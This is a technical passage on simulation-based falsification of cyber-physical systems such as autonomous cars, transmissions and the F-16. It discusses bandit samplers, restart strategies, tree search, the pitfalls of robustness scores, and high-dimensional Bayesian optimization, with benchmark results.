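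A score of 1.36 is also higher than any failure rate can be, which shows how loose the bound is when there is little data. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved that over $n$ pulls the rule chooses an inferior arm at most about $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ times on average, where $\Delta$ is the gap between that arm's rate and the best one. For a gap of 0.2 and a budget of 180 simulations, this limit is over 1,000, so it guarantees nothing. Some exploration is still unavoidable, because Lai and Robbins had already shown that the total loss from pulling inferior arms must grow at least logarithmically with $n$.

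Many versions of the rule multiply the bonus by a constant. *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits* (2025) ran UCB on two arms with different constants and found that the best one depends on the distribution of the rewards, which a tester doesn't know in advance. *Conformal bandits* (2025) reports another criticism, that UCB always makes the same choice after the same history and so can settle too early on a local optimum. In *Thompson sampling in practice*, Shin (2025) recommends a minimum rate of exploration when searching for bugs in computer hardware, so that the search doesn't miss new ones.

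### VerifAI's bandit sampler

VerifAI's developers added a bandit sampler to make searches less sensitive to their first few results. As Viswanadha and colleagues describe, it treats the buckets of the cross-entropy sampler as arms, and every parameter has its own set of arms:

1. Divide each parameter's range into equal buckets.
2. Visit every bucket once, since the formula for $Q_j$ would otherwise divide by zero. With five buckets per parameter, five simulations are enough.
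3. For each parameter separately, compute $Q_j$ for all its buckets and take the bucket with the highest score, breaking ties at random.
4. Draw a value uniformly from each chosen bucket and simulate the resulting scenario.
5. Add one visit to each chosen bucket, and one hit if the run was a counterexample.

In Scenic, the line `param verifaiSamplerType = 'mab'` selects VerifAI's multi-armed bandit sampler. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) used it to test models that predict how other road users will move.

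The published description contradicts itself in two places. In the text, the sampler chooses the arm with the lowest $Q_j$, but in the algorithm it chooses the highest. Only the highest makes sense, because a low score belongs to a bucket with many visits and few counterexamples. The reward $\hat\mu_j$ is also defined in the text as the proportion of counterexamples in a bucket, but the algorithm uses their number. Using the number would change the search completely. The bucket with 10 hits in 50 visits would score 10.43, against 1.36 for the bucket with 5 visits, which could not overtake it until the search had run more than $10^{108}$ simulations. The developers almost certainly intended the proportion, because the theory behind UCB assumes an average reward and the paper's plots show the sampler spreading its tests more widely than cross-entropy does.

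Until the first counterexample, all rewards are zero, so for each parameter the sampler always picks a bucket with the fewest visits. Each successive group of five simulations is therefore a small Latin hypercube, which covers all five buckets of each parameter once, in random combinations. If a system fails exactly when three parameters each lie in one particular bucket, finding the first failure takes 123 simulations on average, compared with 125 for uniform sampling. Like the cross-entropy sampler, this sampler does not use information about how close the safe runs came to failure.

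When there are several requirements, the user can rank them by importance, and the sampler records which ones each run violates. It rewards only the worst kinds of counterexample found so far. Suppose hitting a pedestrian ranks above crossing a lane marking, and a bucket has collected 40 runs that only crossed the marking. Once any run hits the pedestrian, the sampler stops counting those 40 runs towards the bucket's reward but still counts them as visits, which shifts the search towards more serious failures.

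### Scoring each parameter separately

The published algorithm keeps separate scores, so it can't record which combination of buckets failed. The cross-entropy sampler's separate tables have the same limitation.

Suppose a search divides fog, speed and the gap to the car ahead into five buckets each, and each run uses the highest-scoring bucket for each parameter. The car crashes when thick fog coincides with either high speed and a short gap or low speed and a long gap. If the search finds the fast crash first, that run adds one visit and one hit to "thick fog", "high speed" and "short gap". These three buckets now have identical records, and the other four buckets for each parameter have split the same number of runs. Whenever one of the three has the highest score for its parameter, so do the other two, and the sampler selects all three together or none of them. It never again combines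 thick fog with low speed, so it can't find the second crash. Uniform sampling would find it after 125 simulations on average.

This lockstep occurs only when every parameter has the same number of buckets, which is the default for numerical parameters. It makes a second crash easier to find if that crash differs from the first in all three buckets. The chance is then 1 in 64 per exploring run.

An irrelevant parameter gets undeserved credit in the same way. If the search also varies the colour of the car ahead, the colour bucket from the first crash has the same record as the other three buckets. All later crashes of this kind then involve the same range of colours, so an engineer reading the error table may conclude that colour matters.

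More randomness helps only a little. Suppose the sampler ignored the scores 10% of the time for each parameter and picked that parameter's bucket at random. While exploiting the fast crash, it would simulate the slow one about once in 2,700 runs. Restarting with a new random seed works much better. Each search takes about 60 simulations to find its first crash, and the two crashes are equally likely to be found first. A tester therefore sees both after three searches on average, or about 180 simulations.

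### Restarts

Restarts also help a tester who wants only one counterexample. If a search finds one within 100 simulations with probability 0.3, then 15 independent searches find at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.7^{15} \approx 0.995.$$

They use at most 1,500 simulations. A single search of the same length may do little better than 0.3 if it spends most of its time stuck near a safe local minimum.

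Whether to restart a search depends on how its chance of finding a failure changes during a run. With uniform sampling the chance stays the same, so restarting has no effect. A search that learns gets better with time, and restarting it too early discards what it has learned. For example, if Bayesian optimization starts with 50 initial simulations and the tester restarts it every 50 simulations, it never uses their results to choose new ones.

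Restarts help most when search times are heavy-tailed, meaning that a substantial share of searches take far longer than the typical one. Suppose half of all searches succeed after exactly 20 simulations and the other half need 10,000, for an average of 5,010. A tester who restarts after every 20 unsuccessful simulations needs 40 on average.

Choosing the best fixed cut-off requires knowing the distribution of search times. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a restart schedule that works without this knowledge. It uses runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in some unit such as 20 simulations. The expected total search time exceeds that of the best fixed cut-off by at most a logarithmic factor. Their analysis assumes that a run gives no information until it succeeds, but each simulation in a falsification search returns a robustness value, which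 a tool can use to decide when and where to restart.

Breach, a MATLAB falsification toolbox, uses an initial set of simulations to decide where to start local searches. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) describes the setup used in that year's competition. Breach first tested up to 64 corners of the parameter space, where every control point takes an extreme value, then added Halton points to bring the total to 100. It sorted the results by robustness and searched locally from the best ones using Nelder–Mead, which moves a small cluster of points downhill. If Breach consistently finds a counterexample in fewer than 100 simulations, the problem is probably easy, because the local search hasn't begun.

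CMA-ES can restart with a larger population, meaning more scenarios per batch. Auger and Hansen's 2005 version doubles the batch size at every restart. A large batch averages over more of the parameter space, so the search is less likely to get stuck in a narrow dip in robustness. Starting with small batches keeps the number of simulations low if the problem turns out to be easy. For ten parameters, the batches contain 10, 20 and then 40 scenarios. If each run lasts 30 batches, the first three runs take 2,100 simulations, which is practical only with a fast simulator.

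### Adaptive restarts

Random restarts discard everything earlier runs found, but TBOAR, the method proposed in *Trust Region Based Stochastic Optimization with Adaptive Restart* (Mathesen, Pedrielli and Ng, 2017), keeps some of it. A Gaussian process models the function over the whole parameter space, while a local search works inside a small box called a trust region. The local search fits a simple model to the function in the box, moves to the model's lowest point and compares the real improvement with the predicted one. If the real improvement is at most a quarter of the prediction, the search returns to where it was and halves the box. If it is more than three quarters, the search keeps the new point and enlarges the box by 20%. Otherwise, it keeps the new point and the same box size.

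The size of the box also determines how likely the search is to restart. At each check, the local search continues with a probability equal to the box's current size divided by its original size. After one halving the chance of continuing is 50%, and after two it is 25%. When the local search stops, the method adds its final point to the Gaussian process and restarts where the expected improvement is highest.

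The team compared TBOAR with ordinary Bayesian optimization on synthetic functions, and counted a search as successful if its best point lay in a small region around the global minimum. That region covered 5% of the space:

| Function | Budget | TBOAR | Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, a wave of growing height | 500 | 97.8% | 74% |
| One input, eight other local minima | 500 | 89.4% | 91% |
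| Two inputs, six local minima | 200 | 94% | 50% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant. A success rate of 50% is poor for Bayesian optimization with 200 evaluations of a smooth function of two inputs, so a weak implementation may account for part of the gap in the third row. The local models also need many simulations. With ten parameters, a linear model takes 11 and a quadratic model takes 21, so a budget of 180 simulations allows at most eight quadratic models.

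A successor, stochastic optimization with adaptive restart (SOAR), avoids these local models. *Stochastic optimization with adaptive restart* (Mathesen, Pedrielli and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a general framework, and *Falsification of cyber-physical systems with robustness uncertainty quantification through stochastic optimization* (Mathesen, Yaghoubi and colleagues) applies it to falsification. According to Corso and colleagues, SOAR uses one Gaussian process to select promising regions and other, local ones to refine the search inside them. When a region stops yielding improvement, SOAR selects a new one. *A Stochastic Record-Value Approach to Global Simulation Optimization* (2024) adds that SOAR abandons a starting point if the global surrogate indicates that a local search there is unlikely to succeed.

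S-TaLiRo used SOAR for nearly all its benchmarks in the 2020 competition. Khandait later modified it for systems with known discrete modes, so that the search favours hard-to-reach states. The modified version needs a model of the modes, which isn't available in black-box testing.

### Tree search over an input signal

When the scenario includes a signal that changes over time, such as a driver's use of the throttle, a search can build the signal piece by piece. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, do this with a tree-search method best known from programs that play Go. They divide the run into segments of equal length, hold the inputs constant within each segment, and divide the input ranges into a grid, for example three ranges of throttle by five of brake. A path through the tree assigns one of these 15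 cells to each segment, from first to last.

Each step adds one node to the tree. The method walks down from the root, picks a cell it has not yet tried for the next segment, and runs a short local search of 5 to 15 seconds. The search may choose any inputs within the cells fixed so far and is free in all later segments. The lowest robustness it finds becomes the node's value $R$, and every node above takes the minimum of its children's values. Once it has tried all cells below a node, the method chooses among them by a version of UCB:

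$$\left(1 - \frac{R_j}{R_{\max}}\right) + c\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_j}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest value in the tree, $N$ is the number of visits to the parent node and $N_j$ the number to cell $j$. Suppose a parent has 30 visits and $R_{\max}$ is 50. One cell has reached a robustness of 10 in five visits, and another has a robustness of 30 after one. With $c = 0.2$, their scores are 1.03 and 0.92, and the method exploits the first. With $c = 0.5$, they are 1.38 and 1.70, and it explores the second.

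If the tree search ends without a counterexample, a longer local search of up to 300 seconds follows inside the most promising sequence of cells. The team tested this on car and robot models without learned components. The table shows how many of ten searches succeeded, with each local method alone in Breach and then combined with the basic tree search:

| Requirement | Uniform | CMA-ES | with tree | Nelder–Mead | with tree | Annealing | with tree |
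|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed can't stay between 53 and 57 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Speed stays below 100 until second 29, or above 65 in the last second | 0 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Engine speed doesn't plunge within a second of a peak | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Fuel mixture isn't off by over 1% for four seconds | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

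Violating the third requirement takes speeding up first and braking hard at the end, which suits a search that decides the early segments first. The tree's limits totaled 400 to 900 seconds, and the local methods had 900 when run alone, so extra time does not explain the tree's results. On the fuel mixture, however, uniform sampling beat every other method.

The comparison did not include plain restarts. On its own, CMA-ES succeeded in four of ten searches on the third requirement, after 209 seconds on average. If its successes usually come within 300 seconds, three independent 300-second runs in the same 900 seconds would succeed in $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%, of searches, against 70% for the tree. Restarts would not have helped Nelder–Mead as easily, because Breach's version used a fixed sequence of points and would have repeated the same search.

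The tree was shallow, limited to 20 to 40 of the 813,616 nodes possible with 15 cells and five segments. The basic version tries all 15 cells for the first segment before going deeper, which left at most 25 nodes for later segments. A second version, progressive widening, goes deeper before it has tried every cell. It succeeded in all ten searches on the engine-speed requirement with each of the three local methods, but elsewhere the two versions differed little.

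The exploration constant mattered more than the grid. On the third requirement, with a coarser grid and 60 nodes, Zhang and colleagues ran ten searches with each of three local methods. With a constant of 0.02, 7 of the 30 searches succeeded, compared with 19, 20 and 20 for constants of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The number of segments also had to suit the problem. All 30 searches failed with three segments, and only 14 succeeded with ten.

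*Hierarchical Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, 2020) extends the two-layer idea to other choices, and Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) use a bandit to choose which part of a requirement to try to falsify. FalStar, the tool that used the tree search in the 2020 competition, also has an adaptive variant that tends to try signals with few control points before more detailed ones. Both of FalStar's methods build a signal forward in time. Scenario parameters such as a car's colour or starting position have no such order, so a tree search over them would need an arbitrary one.

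## Why can the robustness score mislead a search?

An active sampler treats a safe run with low robustness as closer to a violation than one with high robustness. The definition of robustness guarantees only that the sign of the score shows whether a run is safe. The size of the score depends on the units, how the tester wrote the requirement and how the system reacts, so a search can follow falling scores into a region that contains no counterexample.

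### Flat scores

Some requirements contain only statements that are true or false. One ARCH-COMP requirement for the automatic transmission is, roughly, that whenever the vehicle shifts into first gear, it stays there for at least 2.5 seconds. "In first gear" has no natural margin, so suppose a tool scores it +1 when true and −1 when false. Minima and maxima of these values are also +1 or −1, so the score for the whole requirement is too. A run that stays in first gear for 20 seconds and one that stays for 2.6 seconds both score +1, although the second nearly failed.

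Gear numbers give the search little guidance. In an example from Zhang's thesis, the vehicle must be faster than 35 km/h whenever it is in fourth gear. If the tool measures "not in fourth gear" by the distance between the gear number and 4, a run that passes through third gear at 30 km/h scores at most $\max(1, -5) = 1$. The score then stays at 1, however the search changes the throttle, until a run reaches fourth gear below 36 km/h.

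Lidén Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson (2020), in *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, measured the effect on CMA-ES. They ran 50 searches of up to 300 simulations for each gear requirement, once with standard robustness and once with a score that shows only pass or fail. The table gives the falsification rate and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in successful searches:

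| Shift into | CMA-ES, standard robustness | CMA-ES, pass/fail only | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gear | 36% (11) | 36% (11) | 100% (20) |
| Second gear | 78% (15) | 78% (15) | 100% (18) |
| Third gear | 96% (12) | 96% (12) | 100% (10) |
| Fourth gear | 38% (15) | 38% (15) | 98% (47) |

The first two columns are identical, so standard robustness told us nothing useful to CMA-ES beyond whether a run passed or failed. CMA-ES started each search from one random point and either found a violation almost at once or never did. Uniform sampling kept drawing points from the whole parameter space and nearly always found a violation.

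A tester can replace a flat score with a hand-written one. ATheNA, a MATLAB tool, minimises a weighted average of the robustness and a fitness function that an engineer writes:

$$\text{fitness} = w \cdot \text{robustness} + (1-w) \cdot \text{manual score}.$$

Khandait and colleagues report that ATheNA's team wrote the manual scores for the 2026 competition by reverse-engineering the models. For the first-gear requirement, the team set $w = 0$, which ignores robustness. Their manual score favours throttle values near 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three control points, with hard braking during the first 25 seconds. This nearly describes the counterexample, and an engineer who can't look inside the system could hardly have written it. The manual score for the F-16's ground-collision system is a simpler guess that favours a large initial roll angle and a low initial pitch angle, and it has the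 same weight as robustness.

### Only the worst moment counts

The robustness score for an "always" requirement is the minimum margin over time, so it ignores every moment except the worst. For example, a vehicle must stay below 120 km/h, and a monitor checks its speed at three moments. Run A has margins of 10, 60 and 60 km/h, and run B has margins of 11, 11 and 11. Standard robustness ranks A as closer to failure because its minimum is 10 rather than 11, although a little more throttle at any of the three moments could push B over the limit.

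Additive robustness takes all the moments into account. For two positive values joined by "and", it replaces the minimum with

$$\frac{1}{1/\rho_1 + 1/\rho_2}.$$

If both values are negative, it adds them, and if their signs differ, it takes the minimum as before. "Always" works like a long chain of "and". Run A then scores $1/(1/10 + 1/60 + 1/60) = 7.5$ and run B scores $11/3 \approx 3.7$, so the search ranks B ahead of A. The sign still correctly shows whether the run violated the requirement. But the size now depends on how often the monitor checks. With 30 checks instead of three, run B would score 0.37.

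Additive robustness also makes some flat scores less flat. It adds the two values in an "or" when both are positive, so two true statements score 2 and one true statement with one false statement scores 1. In experiments by Lidén Eddeland and colleagues, additive robustness raised the falsification rate of CMA-ES from 36% to 64% for first gear and from 38% to 76% for fourth gear. Both rates were still below those of uniform sampling.

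Taking the minimum also hides progress made at other moments in the run. If the margin falls to 10 at the fifth second and to 12 at the fifteenth, the robustness is 10, and it would still be 10 if the later margin had been 50. CRLFal, a tool new to the 2026 competition, instead scores each step of the run. According to Khandait and colleagues, it estimates how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation and uses that estimate as a reward for reinforcement learning.

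### The scale problem

Requirements often combine quantities with very different units. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, use the rule that whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the vehicle must be moving faster than 20 km/h. "If P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so the robustness is

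$$\min_t \max\bigl(4000 - \text{rpm}(t),\ \text{speed}(t) - 20\bigr).$$

At 3,000 rpm and 50 km/h, the two margins are 1,000 and 30, and the score at that moment is the larger one, 1,000. Slowing the vehicle to 25 km/h brings it much closer to the forbidden combination but leaves the score at 1,000. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the first margin 60,000. The score for an "or" is the larger margin, so the quantity with large numbers sets it, while the score for an "and" is the smaller margin, so the quantity with small numbers does.

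The obvious remedy is to normalise the signals to a similar size, but it can make the search worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the requirement that speed stay below 135 km/h and engine speed below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the speed signal and its limit by different factors and ran 30 searches with each. Both methods in the table used CMA-ES, and the bandit method is their own:

| Speed multiplied by | Successful searches, Breach | Successful searches, bandit |
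|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 29 |

Multiplying the speed by 10 puts both signals in the thousands, but Breach never succeeded with that factor, because the engine in this model can't reach 4,780 rpm and only the speed limit can fail. The score is the smaller of the two margins. At 100 km/h and 4,600 rpm, the original margins are 35 for the speed and 180 for the engine, so the score follows the speed. Multiplying by 10 raises the speed margin to 350, so the score follows the engine and the search pursues an impossible violation. Breach did best when the speed margin was so small that it almost always set the score. A tester could choose such a factor only by knowing in advance which part of the requirement can fail.

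### Choosing which part to pursue

The bandit method avoids comparing margins in different units. It treats the two sides of an "and" as the arms of a multi-armed bandit and works on one side at a time. The reward for side $i$ is the fraction by which the search has lowered its robustness so far:

$$\text{gain}_i = \frac{\rho_i^{\text{highest}} - \rho_i^{\text{latest}}}{\rho_i^{\text{highest}}}.$$

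Suppose the search has lowered the speed margin from 80 to 20 and the engine margin from 2,000 to 1,500. As fractions of the starting margins, the gains are 0.75 and 0.25, so they would be the same in any units. The UCB rule picks a side, and CMA-ES then proposes the next inputs using only that side's earlier results.

An "or" is harder to falsify because both sides must fail at the same moment. The method therefore scores one side only at moments when the other side already fails. In the engine example, the engine might exceed 4,000 rpm only between the third and fifth seconds. If the lowest speed in that period is 28 km/h, the score for the speed side is 8. If the engine never exceeds 4,000 rpm, the speed side can't guide the search. The method works only if each side is fairly easy to falsify separately.

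Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on 60 requirements in their original units. For eight requirements like the one in the table but with different speed limits, the mean number of successes in 30 searches rose from 14.1 with Breach to 28.2 with the bandit. For two groups of requirements on a neural controller that levitates a magnet, the mean rose only from 20.8 to 22.6 and from 27.2 to 30. The bandit method handles only requirements with a single "and" or "or" joining two parts.

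ForeSee, a tool from 2021, extends the idea to requirements with many nested parts. At every "and" or "or", its QB-robustness (for "quantitative" and "Boolean") measures one part as a number and checks only whether the others are true. Consider the requirement that a car with five gears stay below sixth gear and below 130 km/h. In fifth gear, standard robustness is 1 at every speed up to 129 km/h, because it takes the smaller of the two margins, and the gear margin is 1. If ForeSee measures the speed part, it checks only that the gear part is true, so the score is 130 minus the speed.

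The best part to measure isn't known beforehand, so ForeSee runs a tree search over the structure of the requirement. It tries CMA-ES with each part in turn and returns most often to the parts whose scores it has lowered by the largest fraction. Its developers compared it with Breach on 30 requirements, with 30 searches of up to 900 seconds for each. ForeSee had the higher falsification rate on 25 and Breach on four. On a requirement adapted from the five-gear example, ForeSee succeeded in at least 29 searches and Breach in at most two. Breach did clearly better on a requirement that fails only if all its parts fail and in which every part is hard to falsify. No single part was a good guide there, and ForeSee lost time trying them all.

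*Constrained Optimization for Falsification and Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) also identifies scale as the main obstacle when a solver has to meet several conditions at once. Constrained optimization is another way to avoid this problem, because the solver can lower one quantity while keeping the others within their limits instead of combining them all into one number.

### Jumps from a neural detector

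Changing how the parts of a requirement combine doesn't help if a single margin jumps. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and must stay at least 2 metres away from a pedestrian. Its detector reports the pedestrian at a distance of 30 metres if its confidence is above 0.5, and otherwise misses the pedestrian completely. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes $15^2/(2 \times 6) = 18.75$ metres, so the car stops 11.25 metres away. Thicker fog might have this effect:

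| Fog density | Detector's confidence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 9.25 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 9.25 |
| 62 | 0.49 | −2 |

The detector gets steadily worse, but the score doesn't change until the car hits the pedestrian. Normalising the score, adding it up over time or using a bandit algorithm to choose a part of the requirement wouldn't remove this sudden change, because the requirement has only one part and the car behaves identically in the first three runs.

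A tester who can read the detector's confidence could use the confidence minus 0.5 as a hand-written score. This score falls from 0.45 to 0.01 over the three safe runs, which would lead the search towards thicker fog. This works only if the confidence falls gradually. Low confidence shouldn't count as a violation, because some missed detections are harmless, as in the braking tests of Dreossi and colleagues. The tester can use confidence to guide the search and still judge violations by the requirement on the whole car. Without access to the confidence, the search has to find the failing region by spreading out its tests.

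### Does the solver or the score matter more?

The study by Lidén Eddeland and colleagues covered 19 requirements on six models, including the neural magnet controller and the F-16. It combined four solvers with standard robustness, additive robustness and the pass/fail score, and ran 50 searches of up to 300 simulations for each combination. One solver, SNOBFIT, divides the parameter space into boxes and fits simple local models. Nelder–Mead began with 100 random points. The average falsification rates over the 19 requirements were:

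| Solver | Standard | Additive | Pass/fail only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOBFIT | 76.2% | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| Nelder–Mead | 71.7% | 67.7% | 60.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 67.7% | 62.6% | 59.1% |
| CMA-ES | 67.6% | 72.1% | 41.9% |

Uniform sampling, which needs no score, reached 66.4%. Switching between standard and additive robustness changed a solver's average by about 5 points at most. The gap between the best and worst solver was nearly 9 points with standard robustness and 14 with additive, so the solver mattered more than the choice between these two scores. Removing the graded score altogether had an even larger effect on CMA-ES, which lost 26 points. SNOBFIT lost only 5, probably because it spreads its tests well even when all scores are equal.

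The averages conceal large differences between requirements. SNOBFIT's results on three of them show how far the value of robustness can vary:

| Requirement | Standard | Additive | Pass/fail only | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| F-16 doesn't hit the ground | 40% | 36% | 6% | 2% |
| Nested rule on gaps in a line of five cars | 10% | 28% | 54% | 36% |

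For the first two requirements, searches often succeeded with robustness and almost never without it. For the line of cars, SNOBFIT did best when it ignored the size of the score, and with standard robustness it did worse than uniform sampling. Nelder–Mead with standard robustness also did worse than uniform sampling on the magnet controller, succeeding in 56% of searches compared with 92%. Nine of the 19 requirements concern the same transmission, and two of the others were not falsified by any method, so a different set of requirements could produce a different ranking.

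Many standard benchmarks are also too easy to show whether the robustness score helps. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems Using Adaptive Probabilistic Search* (2021) describes a method that builds an input signal piece by piece, preferring long segments to short ones. A fully random version did as well as the original, which used robustness. The paper calls for benchmarks that separate methods better.

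In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) tested a score that replaces some maxima with averages. They wanted to let a tester and a designer compute robustness together without revealing the requirement or the trajectory to each other, and the cryptography they use handles additions much more efficiently than maxima. In the engine example, margins of 1,000 and 30 would average 515, and slowing the vehicle to 25 km/h would lower the score to 502.5. The vehicle's speed now affects the score, but still much less than the engine does.

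Koll and colleagues compared the averaged score with standard robustness under simulated annealing, using models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16. They tested three requirements per model and ran 100 searches per requirement with each score. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in falsification rate; the lowest p-value was 0.066. The averaged score didn't converge significantly more slowly either. But with that many searches and a falsification rate around 70%, a difference has to reach about 13 percentage points to be significant. They also chose requirements that searches using standard robustness already falsified 55% to 90% of the time, so their result doesn't extend to requirements on which standard robustness fails.

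## What changes with many parameters, or with categories among them?

Parameters add up quickly. An example in VerifAI's documentation describes each car by three position coordinates and a heading, so ten cars need 40 parameters, not counting weather. A signal adds one parameter per control point, so Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues need ten parameters for one throttle and one brake. Many scenarios also include categorical parameters, such as cloud type or car model, whose values have no natural order. VerifAI's code for the traffic-cone scene has ten numerical parameters and three categorical ones.

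### Small targets and large spaces

A search can be hard because the violating region is small or because the parameter space has many dimensions. Only the region's size, as a fraction of the space, affects uniform sampling. If a failure requires each of ten parameters to be in the top tenth of its range, the violating region fills $10^{-10}$ of the space, but if only two of the ten matter, it fills $10^{-2}$. The number of parameters that affect the outcome is called the effective dimension.

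Two systems from earlier sections show that the number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how often uniform sampling finds failures. TaxiNet has six parameters, and it failed in almost half of the random runs by Fremont and colleagues. The F-16 benchmark has three, but uniform sampling falsified it in only one of 50 searches of up to 300 simulations, which suggests that violations occupy roughly 1/15,000 of the parameter space.

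The full dimension matters to methods that rely on distances between scenarios. It weakens the guarantees of Halton points, and it can leave a Gaussian process with almost nothing to learn from. If every parameter runs from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square distance between two random scenarios is $\sqrt{d/6}$. With the squared exponential kernel and the same length scale $\ell$ for every parameter, the correlation at that distance is

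$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{d}{12\,\ell^2}\right).$$

For $\ell = 0.5$, this is 0.51 with two parameters, 0.036 with ten and 0.0000016 with 40. At 40 parameters, a simulation therefore gives practically no information about any scenario except its close neighbours. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) measured the same effect by how much information a set of points could provide. With 24 parameters and a length scale of 0.5, even 5,000 evenly spread points were indistinguishable from independent ones.

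### Searching a smaller space

One remedy is to search fewer dimensions. A random embedding replaces the $d$ parameters with $k$ new ones, $z$, and sets $\theta = Az$, where $A$ is a random matrix, so the surrogate covers only $k$ parameters. REMBO, the best-known method of this kind, can produce values outside the allowed ranges. It moves them to the boundary, so the search tests the boundary too often.

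HeSBO, a later method, avoids this by randomly assigning each original parameter to one of the $k$ new ones, with a random sign. Suppose a failure needs two particular parameters in the top tenth of their ranges, and $k = 4$. The two are assigned to different new parameters with probability 3/4, and the failure remains a 1-in-100 event. They share a new parameter and a sign with probability 1/8, so they rise together and the failure becomes a 1-in-10 event. They share a new parameter but have opposite signs with probability 1/8, so one rises as the other falls and the search can never find the failure. Drawing a new assignment for each restart would protect against that.

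According to Ramezani and colleagues, the embedding method REMBO did about as well as CMA-ES in a 2017 falsification study by Deshmukh and others, but the study used a different embedding for each example and gave no rule for choosing one. A tester of a black box rarely knows the effective dimension and so usually has to guess $k$.

Sparse kernels keep all the parameters but assume that most hardly matter. SAASBO, for instance, gives each parameter a prior that favours no influence, which only strong evidence from the simulations can override. In the tests by Hvarfner and colleagues, it did best on average on synthetic functions in which only four or six parameters had any effect. But it is slow, because it averages over many kernel settings instead of fitting one.

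Additive kernels assume that robustness is a sum of functions of a few parameters each. This works badly when failures depend on a combination that the sum leaves out. Take again the two cars that collide when they reach a junction at nearly the same time, with robustness $|x-y| - 0.05$. Any sum $g(x) + h(y)$ must satisfy

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0),$$

but here the left side is −0.1 and the right side is 1.9. The model would need a component that contains both arrival times, and the tester would have to know that in advance or learn it from the data.

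### Trust regions on falsification problems

For local Bayesian optimization, Ramezani and colleagues tested TuRBO, a method from 2019. TuRBO doubles the box covered by its surrogate after repeated improvements and halves it after repeated failures to improve. When the box gets too small, the method starts again with a new one. They also tested a line search, which looks for low robustness along random lines through the parameter space and uses no surrogate.

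Their benchmarks include two automatic-transmission requirements, AT7 and AT8, with the throttle and brake signals described once by 8 numbers and once by 40. The table gives the falsification rate in 20 searches of up to 1,000 simulations and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in successful searches:

| Method | AT7, 8 parameters | AT7, 40 parameters | AT8, 8 parameters | AT8, 40 parameters |
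|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian optimization | 100% (165) | 0% | 95% (143) | 0% |
| TuRBO with lower confidence bound | 100% (38) | 100% (242) | 100% (79) | 100% (300) |
| Line search | 100% (13) | 100% (121) | 100% (26) | 100% (127) |
| Corners and random points | 100% (130) | 0% | 100% (178) | 0% |

The bottom row suggests that the zeros reflect the small size of the violating region as well as the number of dimensions. The method in that row fits no surrogate, so its zeros can't be due to a surrogate that fits poorly in many dimensions. Half of its simulations were uniform draws, about 10,000 per requirement over the 20 searches, and none of them failed. With 40 parameters, the violating region is therefore probably smaller than 0.03% of the space.

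Using more control points for a signal can shrink the failure region even when the vehicle and the dangerous manoeuvre stay the same. Suppose a vehicle breaks its speed limit only if the throttle stays in the top tenth of its range for 20 seconds. If one control point sets the throttle for that whole period, one random scenario in ten does this. If five control points do, one in 100,000 does. Starting with few control points and adding more later avoids part of the problem.

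TuRBO isn't better everywhere. Ramezani and colleagues report 24 test problems on which the choice of method made a difference, and the average falsification rates depend heavily on where the violations lie:

| Method | 13 problems that corners and random points always solved | The other 11 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian optimization | 97% | 16% |
| TuRBO with lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% |
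| Line search | 91% | 65% |
| Corners and random points | 100% | 9% |

Many of the 13 easier problems have violations at the corners of the parameter space. Standard Bayesian optimization finds them because it often tests the edges, where its surrogate is most uncertain. On one of these problems, with 40 parameters, it succeeded in every search and needed 6 simulations on average, while TuRBO with the lower confidence bound succeeded in 90% of searches and needed 104. Running a few dozen corner and random scenarios before fitting the first surrogate would add little computation and help avoid missing such violations.

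### Longer length scales

For years, researchers widely believed that Bayesian optimization with an ordinary Gaussian process could handle only about 20 parameters. Hvarfner and colleagues argue that the number of parameters was never the real obstacle. The usual priors favour short length scales, and these make a high-dimensional function look hopelessly complicated. Since distances grow with $\sqrt{d}$, they let the length scales grow at the same rate, through the prior

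$$\ell_i \sim \text{LogNormal}\left(\mu_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln d,\ \sigma_0\right), \qquad \mu_0 = \sqrt{2},\ \sigma_0 = \sqrt{3}.$$

The length scale's most likely value is 0.5 for six parameters, 0.65 for ten and 1.29 for 40. The formula for $r$ gives 0.135 in all three cases, so a simulation stays informative about distant scenarios as the number of parameters grows.

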